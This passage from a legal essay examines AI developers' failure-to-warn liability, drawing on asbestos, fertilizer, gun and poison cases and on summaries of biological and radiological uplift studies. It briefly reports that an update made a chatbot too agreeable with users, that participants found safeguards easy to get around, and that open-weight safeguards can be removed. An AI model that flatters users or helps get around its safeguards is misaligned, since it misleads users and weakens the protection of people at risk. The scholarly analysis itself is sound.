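- It presumes either or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely. The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

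The presumption of causation is the closest European equivalent to the presumption in *Pavlides*. If a missing warning about drug interactions made a system defective, and a user then suffered such an interaction, a court could presume that the defect caused the harm, and the developer would have to show that the user would have ignored the warning. Under the American rule, courts presume that the reader would have heeded a warning, whereas the European presumption depends on whether the type of damage is consistent with the type of defect, so it could help a claimant even when little is known about the reader.

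But the EU directive's preamble states that information is not a product and that the rules do not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author had meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. European courts will now have to decide whether a chatbot's bad medical advice is a defect in software or just bad information.

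Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put the directive into national law. The new rules cover products that reach the market after that date. A model released earlier stays under the old rules, although a substantial later update may count as a new product.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and create a federal claim against developers on several grounds, including failure to warn. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue. The bill would also stop developers from disclaiming their liability by contract. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

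The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is the most detailed of the three on who counts as the manufacturer. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published this model bill in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. It covers only models that can work across at least two domains and could cause death or other severe harm if they ran without meaningful human control. Such a model would be a product even if the company delivered it as a service. The bill also attributes harmful outputs to the model, whether or not anybody foresaw them, which responds directly to the distinction in *Garcia* between an app and the ideas within it.

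The developer would count as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else's substantial alteration of the model caused the harm. An alteration would not count if the developer should have known that releasing the model would make it possible. This would close much of the liability gap for open-weight models, whose safeguards a user can remove after downloading the file. Everyone in the chain whose conduct was a legal cause of the harm could owe the victim the full damages and then dispute with the others how to divide them.

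On warnings, the bill says a model could be defective if the developer knew or should have known of a risk and did not give distributors, deployers and users adequate means "to avoid that harm." A court could also draw conclusions against a developer that failed to produce its testing records. This is meant to discourage developers from keeping thin records, but it does not remove the incentive not to investigate that Ramakrishnan describes. The inference applies to whether the model was defective, and the bill, unlike the EU directive, has no presumption of causation. A plaintiff would therefore still depend on each state's ordinary law to show that somebody would have heeded the warning.

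The model bill has no legal force until a legislature enacts it. Even then, it could settle only whether an AI model counts as a product, because a state cannot override Section 230 or the First Amendment. Congress could amend Section 230, but it could not change the First Amendment by ordinary legislation.

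## What developers know about dangerous capabilities

In both strict liability and negligence claims, the plaintiff has to show that the developer knew or should have known of the danger. Actual knowledge is what people at the company had learned, and plaintiffs prove it with test results, internal messages and the company's publications. Constructive knowledge is what the law attributes to a developer because an expert in its position would have discovered it.

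AI developers are unusual defendants because they publish so much of the evidence themselves. A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, tests and risks. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has stated in recent cards that its models could help people make weapons. A card might conceivably count as a warning, but a plaintiff would first use it to prove that the developer knew of the danger.

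### *Borel v. Fibreboard* and the duty to find out

The best-known statement of the rule on constructive knowledge comes from an asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973). Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969, and he died of a related cancer before the trial. He had known for years that the dust was bad for him, but he and the other workers believed it dissolved in the lungs.

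The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968, but the evidence was against them. A case of asbestosis in a textile worker was discovered in England in 1924, reports of cases among American insulation workers began by 1934, and one expert testified that "dozens and dozens" of articles on asbestos had appeared before 1935. None of the manufacturers had ever tested their products' effects on the people who worked with them. The Fifth Circuit applied the same expert standard that it later used in *Pavlides*. It also required manufacturers to test their own products, with as much research as the danger warranted, rather than wait for others to discover the harm.

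The asbestos manufacturers' evidence included a survey of insulation workers in naval shipyards, published in 1945, that resembles some of the evidence AI developers have. The researchers found only three cases of asbestosis and concluded that the work was relatively safe. But 95 percent of the workers had been in the trade for less than ten years, and the disease usually takes ten to twenty-five years to show, so the survey was unlikely to find many cases. The researchers also cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would have produced far more disease. The court thought the jury could find the danger foreseeable despite the survey.

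Under *Borel*, a developer that never tested a model for dangerous capabilities could still lose if a competent developer would have run the tests and found the danger. But the danger must have been reasonably foreseeable or scientifically discoverable, a limit the California Supreme Court also recognized in *Anderson*. Doctors had been publishing on asbestos for decades before Borel fell ill, whereas much of the leading science on a new model may be inside the company that built it.

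### How an uplift study works

The uplift study is the nearest thing AI developers have to examining workers' lungs. Researchers recruit people who resemble those they worry about, usually novices with little training in biology. In the simplest design, they randomly divide participants into two groups. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can use AI models. Everyone gets the same task, which may be a set of written problems, a plan for experts to grade, or laboratory work that needs some of the same skills as dangerous work. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

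Researchers go to this trouble because a model's test scores are a poor guide to what people can do with it. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, points out that it was unclear whether a novice could turn those answers into laboratory work. The novice might not know what to ask, or might not notice a wrong answer.

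*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial, by the nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, spent eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received no instructions beyond the goal of each task. Half could use the best models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

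The models made no measurable difference to the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But so few people finished that the comparison is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but that interval was also wide and included no effect. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the trial tracked.

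Under an expert standard, evidence of what experts expected is relevant. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 people with strong forecasting records to predict the trial's results before learning them. Surveys like this could help either side in court because they record what people in the field expected at a given date.

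The same generation of models greatly improved novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of tasks and up to 13 hours for the hardest. With AI, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They outscored experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The models often did better working alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement lowered accuracy. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers from the two studies that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

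Amazon ran the largest study of planning, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 527 non-experts to play an attacker and write plans in one of four fields: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. Some had an unreleased model from the start, some never had it, and some wrote a plan without it and then revised the plan with its help. Experts graded the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

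To count as material, the improvement had to be statistically significant and cover at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for new plans and for revised ones. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans did not, but the standard was demanding, so there may still have been a real effect. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the grades reflect experts' guesses about what would have worked.

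Newer models seem to help more, at least on paper. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology uplift trial in which participants without AI averaged 0.27 out of 1 and those with the best version of the model averaged 0.68. Participants using Mythos Preview made 4.3 critical mistakes on average, compared with 6.6 for those using the earlier Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues tested older models and warned that their results might change as models and users improve. A developer that relied in 2026 on their weak laboratory result from 2025 would be in much the same position as the manufacturers with their shipyard survey.

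The studies bear differently on knowledge and causation. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, about 3 in 10 successes with its help would not have happened without it. That is too few for a court to infer that the model probably made the difference in a given case. A duty to warn has no such threshold. *Borel* drew on a case about a polio vaccine that gave the disease to roughly one recipient in a million, where the court still required a warning because the harm was so severe. But that case concerned a risk to the person taking the vaccine, and the people most at risk from a biological weapon took no part in the chat.

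### What developers have concluded about their own models

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of security measures and filters. Its policy requires ASL-3 for models that could substantially help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had decided that it could no longer rule out this capability in Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had it. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was the model's performance in Anthropic's uplift trials on acquiring bioweapons. Gupta and colleagues list the uplift as 2.53-fold for Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released under the lower ASL-2.

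OpenAI did much the same two months later. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, it classified a model as "High" in biological and chemical capability for the first time. It called the decision precautionary and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Anthropic's statements have since become more direct. *CB Threat Models*, from the same online digest, defines CB-1, a category Anthropic now uses, as the ability to significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The digest records that Anthropic thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed this threshold, but considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with its safeguards in place. In the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that it would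 "treat" the model as having CB-1 capabilities, and that it thought the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic used the same wording for Opus 5, but in the later card for Mythos 5.1 it judged that the model has these capabilities. With some uncertainty, it still placed Mythos 5.1 below its next category, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

This change of verb would matter a good deal to a plaintiff's lawyer, because a company's own statements are generally admissible against it in an American court. "We judge that the model has" the capability comes very close to an admission of actual knowledge. "We cannot rule it out" is weaker. Taking a precaution does not amount to admitting that the danger exists, and a court that treated every precaution as a confession would give companies a reason to take fewer of them. Even so, a company that cannot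 rule out a catastrophic danger after testing for it can hardly claim that the danger was unforeseeable. The precautionary wording may defeat a claim of actual knowledge, but it is good evidence of constructive knowledge.

Some developers have reached the opposite conclusion about similar test scores. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam, an open-weight model, scored 61 percent on a written test about laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, compared with 31 percent for human experts. But a small trial with human participants found no material uplift, and the company classified Beam's effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited." That could well be right, given how little the 2025 models helped in a real laboratory, but a small trial is poor evidence that there is no uplift.

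Reflection AI also ran the pathogen test on 12 other open-weight models, and all of them outscored the experts. Any developer with a comparable model is now on notice that the model probably contains more knowledge of this work than most specialists have. A company that released such a model without checking what novices could do with it would have trouble arguing that no expert would have thought to check.

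### A general capability and a specific danger

The law requires knowledge of the specific danger that caused the harm. In the boat case, knowing that boats can sink was not enough. A developer can argue that knowing its model is good at biology is just as general.

For the best-documented risks, the argument that developers know too little to warn is not very convincing. The asbestos manufacturers did not know which insulation workers would fall ill, and the vaccine maker could not have identified the one recipient in a million who would be harmed. It was enough that they knew, or should have known, what kind of harm would occur, how it came about and roughly whom it threatened. Anthropic's description of CB-1 covers the kind of harm, the kind of person who would cause it and what the model contributes. The general duty to warn about a product has never required knowing that a particular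 user is planning an attack.

A high score on a written test is less specific evidence of danger, because it shows only that the model has the knowledge. Graded plans are more specific, and success in a laboratory is the most specific. However, the evidence is strongest for written tests and weakest for laboratory success, which makes it harder for plaintiffs to prove their case.

The developer has a better argument that the model it knows to be dangerous is not the one it released. Researchers often measure uplift with the safeguards off, but the public gets the model with them on. Gupta and colleagues report that after Amazon found radiological uplift, it trained the model further and updated its content filters. They report that when Amazon repeated the tests, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. If somebody later misused that model, the early result would prove that Amazon had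 known about a danger it then tried to remove. The plaintiff would also need evidence that Amazon knew, or should have known, that the fix could fail.

Some evidence of that kind exists for the models of 2025. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to dangerous work despite the safeguards. This figure is self-reported, and the filters have since changed. The plaintiff's task is easier with open-weight models, because any developer can foresee that some users will remove the safeguards.

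The evidence about pathogens does not help the families now suing OpenAI, because it does not show that the company knew its model gave bad advice about mixing drugs or could deepen a delusion. They need evidence about their own kind of harm, and some of it comes from OpenAI. In October 2025, the company estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate shows that OpenAI knew roughly how many vulnerable people were using its product, but not that it knew the product made them worse.

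The current complaints focus on testing that OpenAI allegedly skipped. As Ramakrishnan recounts, Adam Raine's parents and several other plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety tests on GPT-4o into one week to launch it a day before a Google product, and that its chief executive overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and that GPT-4o passed. If a jury believes the plaintiffs, they could argue under *Borel* that OpenAI should be treated as knowing whatever proper tests would have revealed, but they would still have to show what that was.

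### Knowledge gained after release

Under the traditional rule, a maker's liability depends on what it knew or should have known when it sold the product. AMF had no control over Sam Pavlides's boat after selling it to him, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers and can change it overnight. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model agree with people too readily.

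A court could deal with this by treating each conversation as a new supply of the product and judging the developer by what it knew that day. That seems sensible for a subscription service. If a developer learns in March that its model gives dangerous advice about a common drug, a user who follows the advice in June has a much better claim than one who followed it in January. This approach also fits negligence law, which covers continuing conduct. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it keeps selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

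If a court instead treats the original release as the sale, the plaintiff can rely on the duty to warn existing customers that Sharkey favors. Under § 10 of the 1998 Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to give such a warning if a reasonable person in its position would have given one. That depends on four conditions:

1. The product carries a substantial risk, and the seller is aware of it or would be if it had taken reasonable care.
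2. The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they don't know of the risk.
3. A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Not every state recognizes this duty, and for ordinary goods it often fails on the second or third condition, because a toaster company does not know who owns its toasters. A developer with account holders can message all of them the next time they log in, at almost no cost. The duty is far less useful against the developer of an open-weight model, because the developer may not know who downloaded it. It also doesn't help if the only people who could act on the warning are those who want to do harm.

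When a company adopts a safety measure after an injury, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the injured plaintiff from using it to prove that the product had needed a warning. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to fix things. If OpenAI adds a notice about drug interactions in May, somebody hurt in April generally can't use the notice in federal court to prove that a warning was needed. Somebody hurt in July by an older model that never got the notice could use it, because OpenAI adopted it before that injury. A company that updates its models every few weeks will therefore build up a long, dated record of the dangers it knew about.

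The European Union's new directive deals with continuing control more explicitly. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. But the relevant period includes all the time the product was under the manufacturer's control, which for a hosted model lasts until the company switches it off.

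### Reports under California and New York law

Two state statutes are likely to produce more evidence of actual knowledge. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and results, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The statute bars false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

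Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the deadline is 24 hours and the report can go to another suitable authority. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. This retention requirement could be the most useful provision for plaintiffs. The public can't obtain the incident reports through a records request, but this does not by itself prevent a court from ordering the company to hand over its own copies.

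New York's RAISE Act is similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office said that large developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services would oversee them, beginning on January 1, 2027. Ramakrishnan notes that both statutes require safety protocols that cover misuse by people as well as a model's own malfunctions.

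Neither statute lets an injured person sue under it, so the statutes help a plaintiff only through the documents, which will cover only some cases. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A teenager's overdose is far below that threshold. The definition fits a failure-to-warn claim about weapons rather well, because it includes expert-level help with making biological weapons but excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form. An uplift study makes a similar comparison. A developer that reports such a risk has more or less conceded that its model adds something to what a search engine provides.

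### Whether liability discourages developers from looking

All this evidence exists because developers looked for it, and Ramakrishnan argues that liability gives them a reason to stop. Records of careful testing can help a company prove that it was diligent, but plaintiffs' lawyers can also use them as evidence about causation and to show that the company knew of the risk, which can add punitive damages to compensation. The problem is familiar from litigation over toxic chemicals. He worries about it more in AI because almost all the expertise is inside the companies, and society depends on them to discover risks that nobody yet understands.

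In his example, a developer that hosts its own model keeps logs, which may prove after a cyberattack that the attacker used that model. A developer that publishes the weights for anyone to download has no such logs, so the victims may never prove which model the attacker used. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore favors developers that choose the riskier kind of release. Under a negligence rule, the company at least has to weigh this advantage against the chance that a jury will find the release itself careless.

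In *Borel*, none of the manufacturers had tested their products, and they lost anyway. Constructive knowledge therefore weakens the incentive to avoid testing, but an example with invented numbers shows why it doesn't remove it. Suppose a model causes an injury worth $10 million in compensation, and a jury would add $30 million in punitive damages if the company had known of the danger and kept quiet. A developer that tested, found the danger and said nothing would owe $40 million. A developer that never tested would owe at most $10 million, and perhaps nothing, because the plaintiff has to prove that a test would have revealed the danger. If the chance of proving that is one in two, the developer's expected liability is $5 million. Without the rule in *Borel* it would be zero, but $5 million is still much less than $40 million.

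But those numbers leave out the developer that tests and then acts on the results. If a $1 million fix would prevent the injury, testing is the cheapest option. Amazon's handling of radiological risk looks like an example, since the company found the problem, reduced it and published a full account, though companies are presumably less willing to publish problems they couldn't fix. Liability is therefore likely to discourage testing mainly where a company fears finding a problem it can't fix at a reasonable cost. Dangerous uplift may often be such a problem, because much of the knowledge that would help an attacker also helps medical researchers.

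Constructive knowledge is also hard to establish when only the developer could have discovered the risk. Outsiders can study a released model, as Active Site and Scale AI, the company behind the study of computer-based tasks, both did. But nobody outside the developer can study an unreleased model without its permission. If the developer chooses not to look, there may be no published evidence, comparable to medical journals, to show what it should have known. The developer could not defend that choice by showing that every rival had made it too. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not carrying a working radio receiver, even though many owners went without one. The radio cost little compared with the cargo it would have saved. A plaintiff could make the same argument about an uplift study that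 the developer never ran, but would still have to guess what the study would have found.

A second reply is that the law can make developers investigate. Ramakrishnan says makers of cars and chemicals test for dangers partly because regulators require it, and he thinks AI has no comparable regime. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have begun to fill that gap, but SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company with enough revenue to be covered. The EU's AI Act goes further, requiring developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to report serious incidents. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this class.

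Kierans and colleagues are more optimistic than Ramakrishnan about companies' own interests. They cite research in the nuclear industry, based partly on interviews with judges, attorneys and insurers, that found good records of safety work can reduce a company's liability and make insurance easier to get. But they also describe how Japanese nuclear regulation before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge while everyone complied with the formal procedures. A company can meet a testing requirement in the same way, avoiding uncomfortable findings, particularly when it designs the test and sets the passing score.

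Ramakrishnan would consider extra damages for developers that fail to investigate harms or to hire credible outside evaluators, and in the worst cases personal liability for their officers and directors. He doubts that these measures would be enough, and concludes that the law must require developers to look for risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do. He seems right about risks that are new, hard to fix and visible only from inside a company. His objection is much weaker for claims about biological uplift, because so much evidence is already public that a developer gains little by not collecting its own.

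## Whether there is a duty to warn when the user means harm

A developer may know that its model could help someone build a weapon, but the user it would have to warn is the person building it. Warnings are meant to help people avoid harm, whereas a malicious user intends to harm someone else. American courts have faced this problem with fertilizer, poison and guns, and have mostly refused to find that the maker owed anyone a warning. They have been more receptive to claims that a seller supplied a plainly dangerous customer, or that someone who knew of a threat failed to protect the intended victim.

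### Foreseeable misuse and superseding cause

The duty to warn covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee. In *Moran v. Fabergé* (1975), a teenager in Maryland tried to scent a burning candle by pouring cologne on it. The cologne ignited and burned her friend, Nancy Moran. Fabergé had never imagined this use, but Maryland's highest court sided with Moran because the company could foresee that cologne would sometimes come near a flame and had not warned that it was flammable.

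Moran's friend meant no harm, but when the misuse is a deliberate crime, the maker can argue that the crime was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. Under the 1965 Restatement, this argument fails if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel clerk who gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot blame the resulting assault entirely on the stranger.

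This exception seems to fit dangerous uplift well. Developers filter questions about weapons because they expect some people to ask them with bad intentions. In defining CB-1, Anthropic has described the kinds of attacker and attack it worries about. A company that has written this down can hardly claim that it could not have imagined such an attack. But the courts in the fertilizer cases required much more than a crime that somebody could imagine.

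### Obvious dangers and what the user already knew

A maker does not have to warn of a danger that is obvious or generally known, such as the risk of being cut by a kitchen knife. The rule depends on what ordinary users know, so it can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff was unusually ignorant of the danger.

Courts apply the rule less strictly when a warning could have told the user something besides the danger. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1999), a 17-year-old lost his hand in a meat grinder after his employer had removed the safety guard. Everyone knows that meat grinders are dangerous, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the verdict in his favor because he might not have known that guards existed and that he could ask for one. This reasoning helps people who would prefer a safer way to do the same thing, but an attacker would not prefer one.

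The actual-knowledge defense depends on what the particular user knew. If he already knew the specific danger, he would have learned nothing from a warning. When the Fifth Circuit sent the boat case back, AMF still had the chance to prove that Sam Pavlides knew the specific danger.

Both rules depend on how one describes the danger of a model. If the danger is that guns and poisons kill, it is obvious, and the attacker intends to use it. A plaintiff would do better to argue that the danger is the model giving correct, usable instructions to people who could not otherwise have worked them out. That danger is not obvious, and much of the public may not know about it. But an attacker discovers it by using the model, so by the time he has the help he needs, he already knows what the warning would have told him.

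An attacker's victims may not know about the danger, in which case the actual-knowledge defense does not apply to them directly. But they still don't have a good warning claim, because a warning to the attacker would have been pointless and a warning to the victims would have helped only if they could have acted on it.

### The fertilizer bombs

In April 1995, a truck bomb made with ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA* (1998), people injured in the bombing sued ICI, which they said had made the fertilizer. They alleged that the fertilizer was too easy to detonate and that ICI should have warned the businesses supplying it to the public that criminals could misuse it.

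They lost in the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Oklahoma and several nearby states. Under Oklahoma law, the duty to warn extended only to ordinary users and consumers of the product, so ICI had no duty to tell its suppliers that a criminal might make a bomb. This is the suit Ramakrishnan cites, in which the design claim failed because the fertilizer met a farmer's expectations.

The court also rejected the negligence claim, and its reasons matter more for AI. The plaintiffs pointed out that people had made fertilizer bombs before, including one that exploded at the University of Wisconsin in 1970. The Tenth Circuit answered that only a small number of people could find the right ingredients, mix them properly and set the bomb off. It said they were not a "recognizable percentage" of the population, a phrase from the Restatement's commentary on crimes that a careless person ought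 to expect. The court therefore held that the bombing was unforeseeable and was a superseding cause.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the World Trade Center, also lost when it sued fertilizer makers over the 1993 terrorist bombing there. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian Corp.* (1999), it argued that the companies should have made their products harder to turn into explosives and should have warned of the danger. The Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal. The terrorists had combined the fertilizer with other chemicals to make something quite different from what the companies sold. The court held that the makers had no duty to guard against such a use and that the bombing was not a natural or probable consequence of any defect in their products.

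A developer could cite both cases, but relying on the argument about difficulty would be risky. In *Gaines-Tabb*, the Tenth Circuit thought a bombing was unforeseeable partly because so few people had the skill. Uplift means that more people can do what previously required skill, so stronger evidence of uplift would weaken this part of the defense.

Even so, the percentage might stay tiny. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one adult in a million wants to carry out a catastrophic attack. In a country of 260 million adults, that is 260 people. If 2 percent of them could succeed with textbooks and a search engine, about 5 people could carry out an attack. If 5 percent could succeed with a model, 13 people could. The model has more than doubled the number of people who could succeed, but 13 people are still only one adult in 20 million, and a court that follows the Tenth Circuit literally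 would say that nobody could foresee them.

That seems the wrong approach to a catastrophe. Negligence law usually weighs the burden of a precaution against the probability of the harm multiplied by its severity, so even a very small probability can justify a lot of precaution if thousands of people might die. A risk of about one in a million was enough to require a warning about the polio vaccine. The best counterargument is that the same reasoning would apply to sellers of trucks, chemistry textbooks and fertilizer, all of which some future murderer will use. Courts have limited liability to foreseeable harms largely to avoid this, and a plaintiff needs some reason why harm from a model is foreseeable when harm from those products is not.

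### Sodium nitrite sold on Amazon

Sodium nitrite is a meat preservative that is poisonous in large amounts. Families of people who bought it on Amazon and used it to kill themselves have sued the company. They allege that Amazon knew from earlier deaths why some customers were buying it and kept selling it. The cases show how courts treat a customer who wants a product because it is deadly, although these buyers were not trying to hurt anyone else.

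In *McCarthy v. Amazon.com* (2023), the parents of two teenagers argued that the warnings should have included more about how lethal the chemical was and what to do after swallowing it. A federal judge in Seattle dismissed the case. The danger was known, and the teenagers had bought the chemical because of it, so Amazon did not have to add to the warnings.

The parents' complaint about emergency instructions deserved more attention than this reasoning gives it. A person can know that a poison kills and still not know that doctors can treat it, and some people change their minds. A warning that treatment exists would resemble the one in the meat grinder case, since it would tell the user about a way to avoid the harm. It would not help when the user means to hurt somebody else, because the victim is the one who needs treatment.

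Families who sued in Washington's state courts argued more broadly that Amazon was negligent to sell the chemical to the public at all. An appeals court ruled for Amazon because it considered suicide a superseding cause. In February 2026 the Washington Supreme Court reportedly reversed and let the claims go forward, holding that a suicide does not automatically break the chain of causation when it is what the seller should have guarded against. If so, the families still have to prove their case, but the ruling would be a significant victory for a claim about selling the product rather than the wording of its label.

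### Guns

Victims of gun crime have rarely succeeded with warning claims, because the danger of a gun is obvious. Thomas Delahanty, a police officer wounded in the 1981 attempt to assassinate President Reagan, sued the maker of the revolver. In *Delahanty v. Hinckley* (1989), the highest court of the District of Columbia held that the company had no duty to warn of a danger that everyone recognizes.

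The plaintiffs in *Hamilton v. Beretta U.S.A. Corp.* (2001) avoided this problem because their claim did not depend on warnings. Relatives of people killed with handguns, along with one wounded survivor, argued that manufacturers had supplied an illegal market by marketing and distributing their guns carelessly. A federal jury in Brooklyn found several companies negligent and awarded damages to the survivor. On appeal, the federal court asked New York's highest court whether the companies had owed the victims any duty, and that court said they had not. A gun usually passed through a distributor, a dealer and a first buyer before it reached a criminal, and the manufacturers did not control the people at the end of that chain. The court also worried about the number of potential plaintiffs, since such a duty might extend to anyone who was shot. It left open whether a company could be liable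 if it knew that a particular distributor was supplying criminals.

The victim did win a Florida case in which the seller had dealt with the attacker in person. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart Corp.* (1997), a man who had been drinking heavily bought a rifle at a K-Mart and shot his former girlfriend, Deborah Kitchen, leaving her quadriplegic. The Florida Supreme Court held that she could recover for negligent entrustment, supplying something dangerous to someone the supplier knows, or should know, is likely to hurt people with it. A label on the rifle would have made no difference, but the clerk could have looked at the customer and refused the sale.

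Since 2005 the federal Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act has blocked most suits against gun makers and dealers over crimes committed with their products, though it has an exception for negligent entrustment. In 2025 the US Supreme Court relied on the Act to end a suit in which Mexico accused American gun companies of aiding illegal sales. The Act covers only firearms, ammunition and their parts, so it doesn't protect AI developers, but they can still cite the older reasoning in *Delahanty* and *Hamilton*, which did not depend on the Act.

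### How a chat system differs from a bag of fertilizer

ICI sold a uniform product to a business that resold it to strangers. A developer that runs its own chat system differs from ICI in at least three ways that help an injured bystander's case.

A chat system tailors its answer to the user's question, materials and mistakes. In the Port Authority's case, the terrorists supplied the skill that turned fertilizer into a bomb, so the makers could argue that the result was no longer their product. A developer can't argue this as easily if its model supplied the skill. The closest precedent may be *Remsburg v. Docusearch* (2003), in which a man paid an online information broker to find out where a young woman named Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. The New Hampshire Supreme Court held that a broker must use reasonable care before it sells information about someone to a client,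 because stalking is a foreseeable result. The broker had sold only accurate information and did not know why the client wanted it.

The broker in *Remsburg* sold private facts about one woman, so the potential victim was identifiable. A model that explains how a pathogen spreads gives a nursing student the same explanation it gives a user who means harm, and no potential victim is identifiable. A court could easily accept a duty for the broker and reject one for the model's developer.

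ICI never met the bomber, and the manufacturers in *Hamilton* were several sales removed from the shooters. A developer's computers receive every word a user types, so its position is more like that of K-Mart, which dealt with the buyer in person. But a company does not necessarily know everything on its servers, and most conversations are never read by a person. The argument for liability is much stronger once an automated system has flagged an account and an employee has looked at it.

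An AI model can decline a request and its developer can close the user's account, whereas a bag of fertilizer works for anyone who opens it. This difference matters because courts have often excused makers on the ground that they could do nothing about criminals short of withdrawing a useful product from everyone else. A developer has less drastic options, though they are imperfect because a refusal also turns away honest people who ask the same question, and a banned user may open another account.

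These differences from *Gaines-Tabb* weaken the defenses based on superseding cause and remoteness, but they do little to support a failure-to-warn claim. If a developer could see that a user was planning a murder and could refuse to help, its fault was in helping, and a warning would not have corrected that. The differences mostly support claims for defective design, negligence or negligent entrustment. Negligent entrustment traditionally concerns lending or selling a physical thing, so a court would have to decide whether access to an account counts.

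The differences also largely disappear with open-weight models. A developer that publishes its weights cannot see or stop the conversations, so it is in roughly ICI's position. But it chose to give up that control, and a plaintiff could argue that the choice itself was careless.

### Warning other people about a user

In the boat, fertilizer and sodium nitrite cases, plaintiffs wanted warnings about products. A different body of law covers warnings about a person, and plaintiffs in the AI cases often use "failure to warn" for both.

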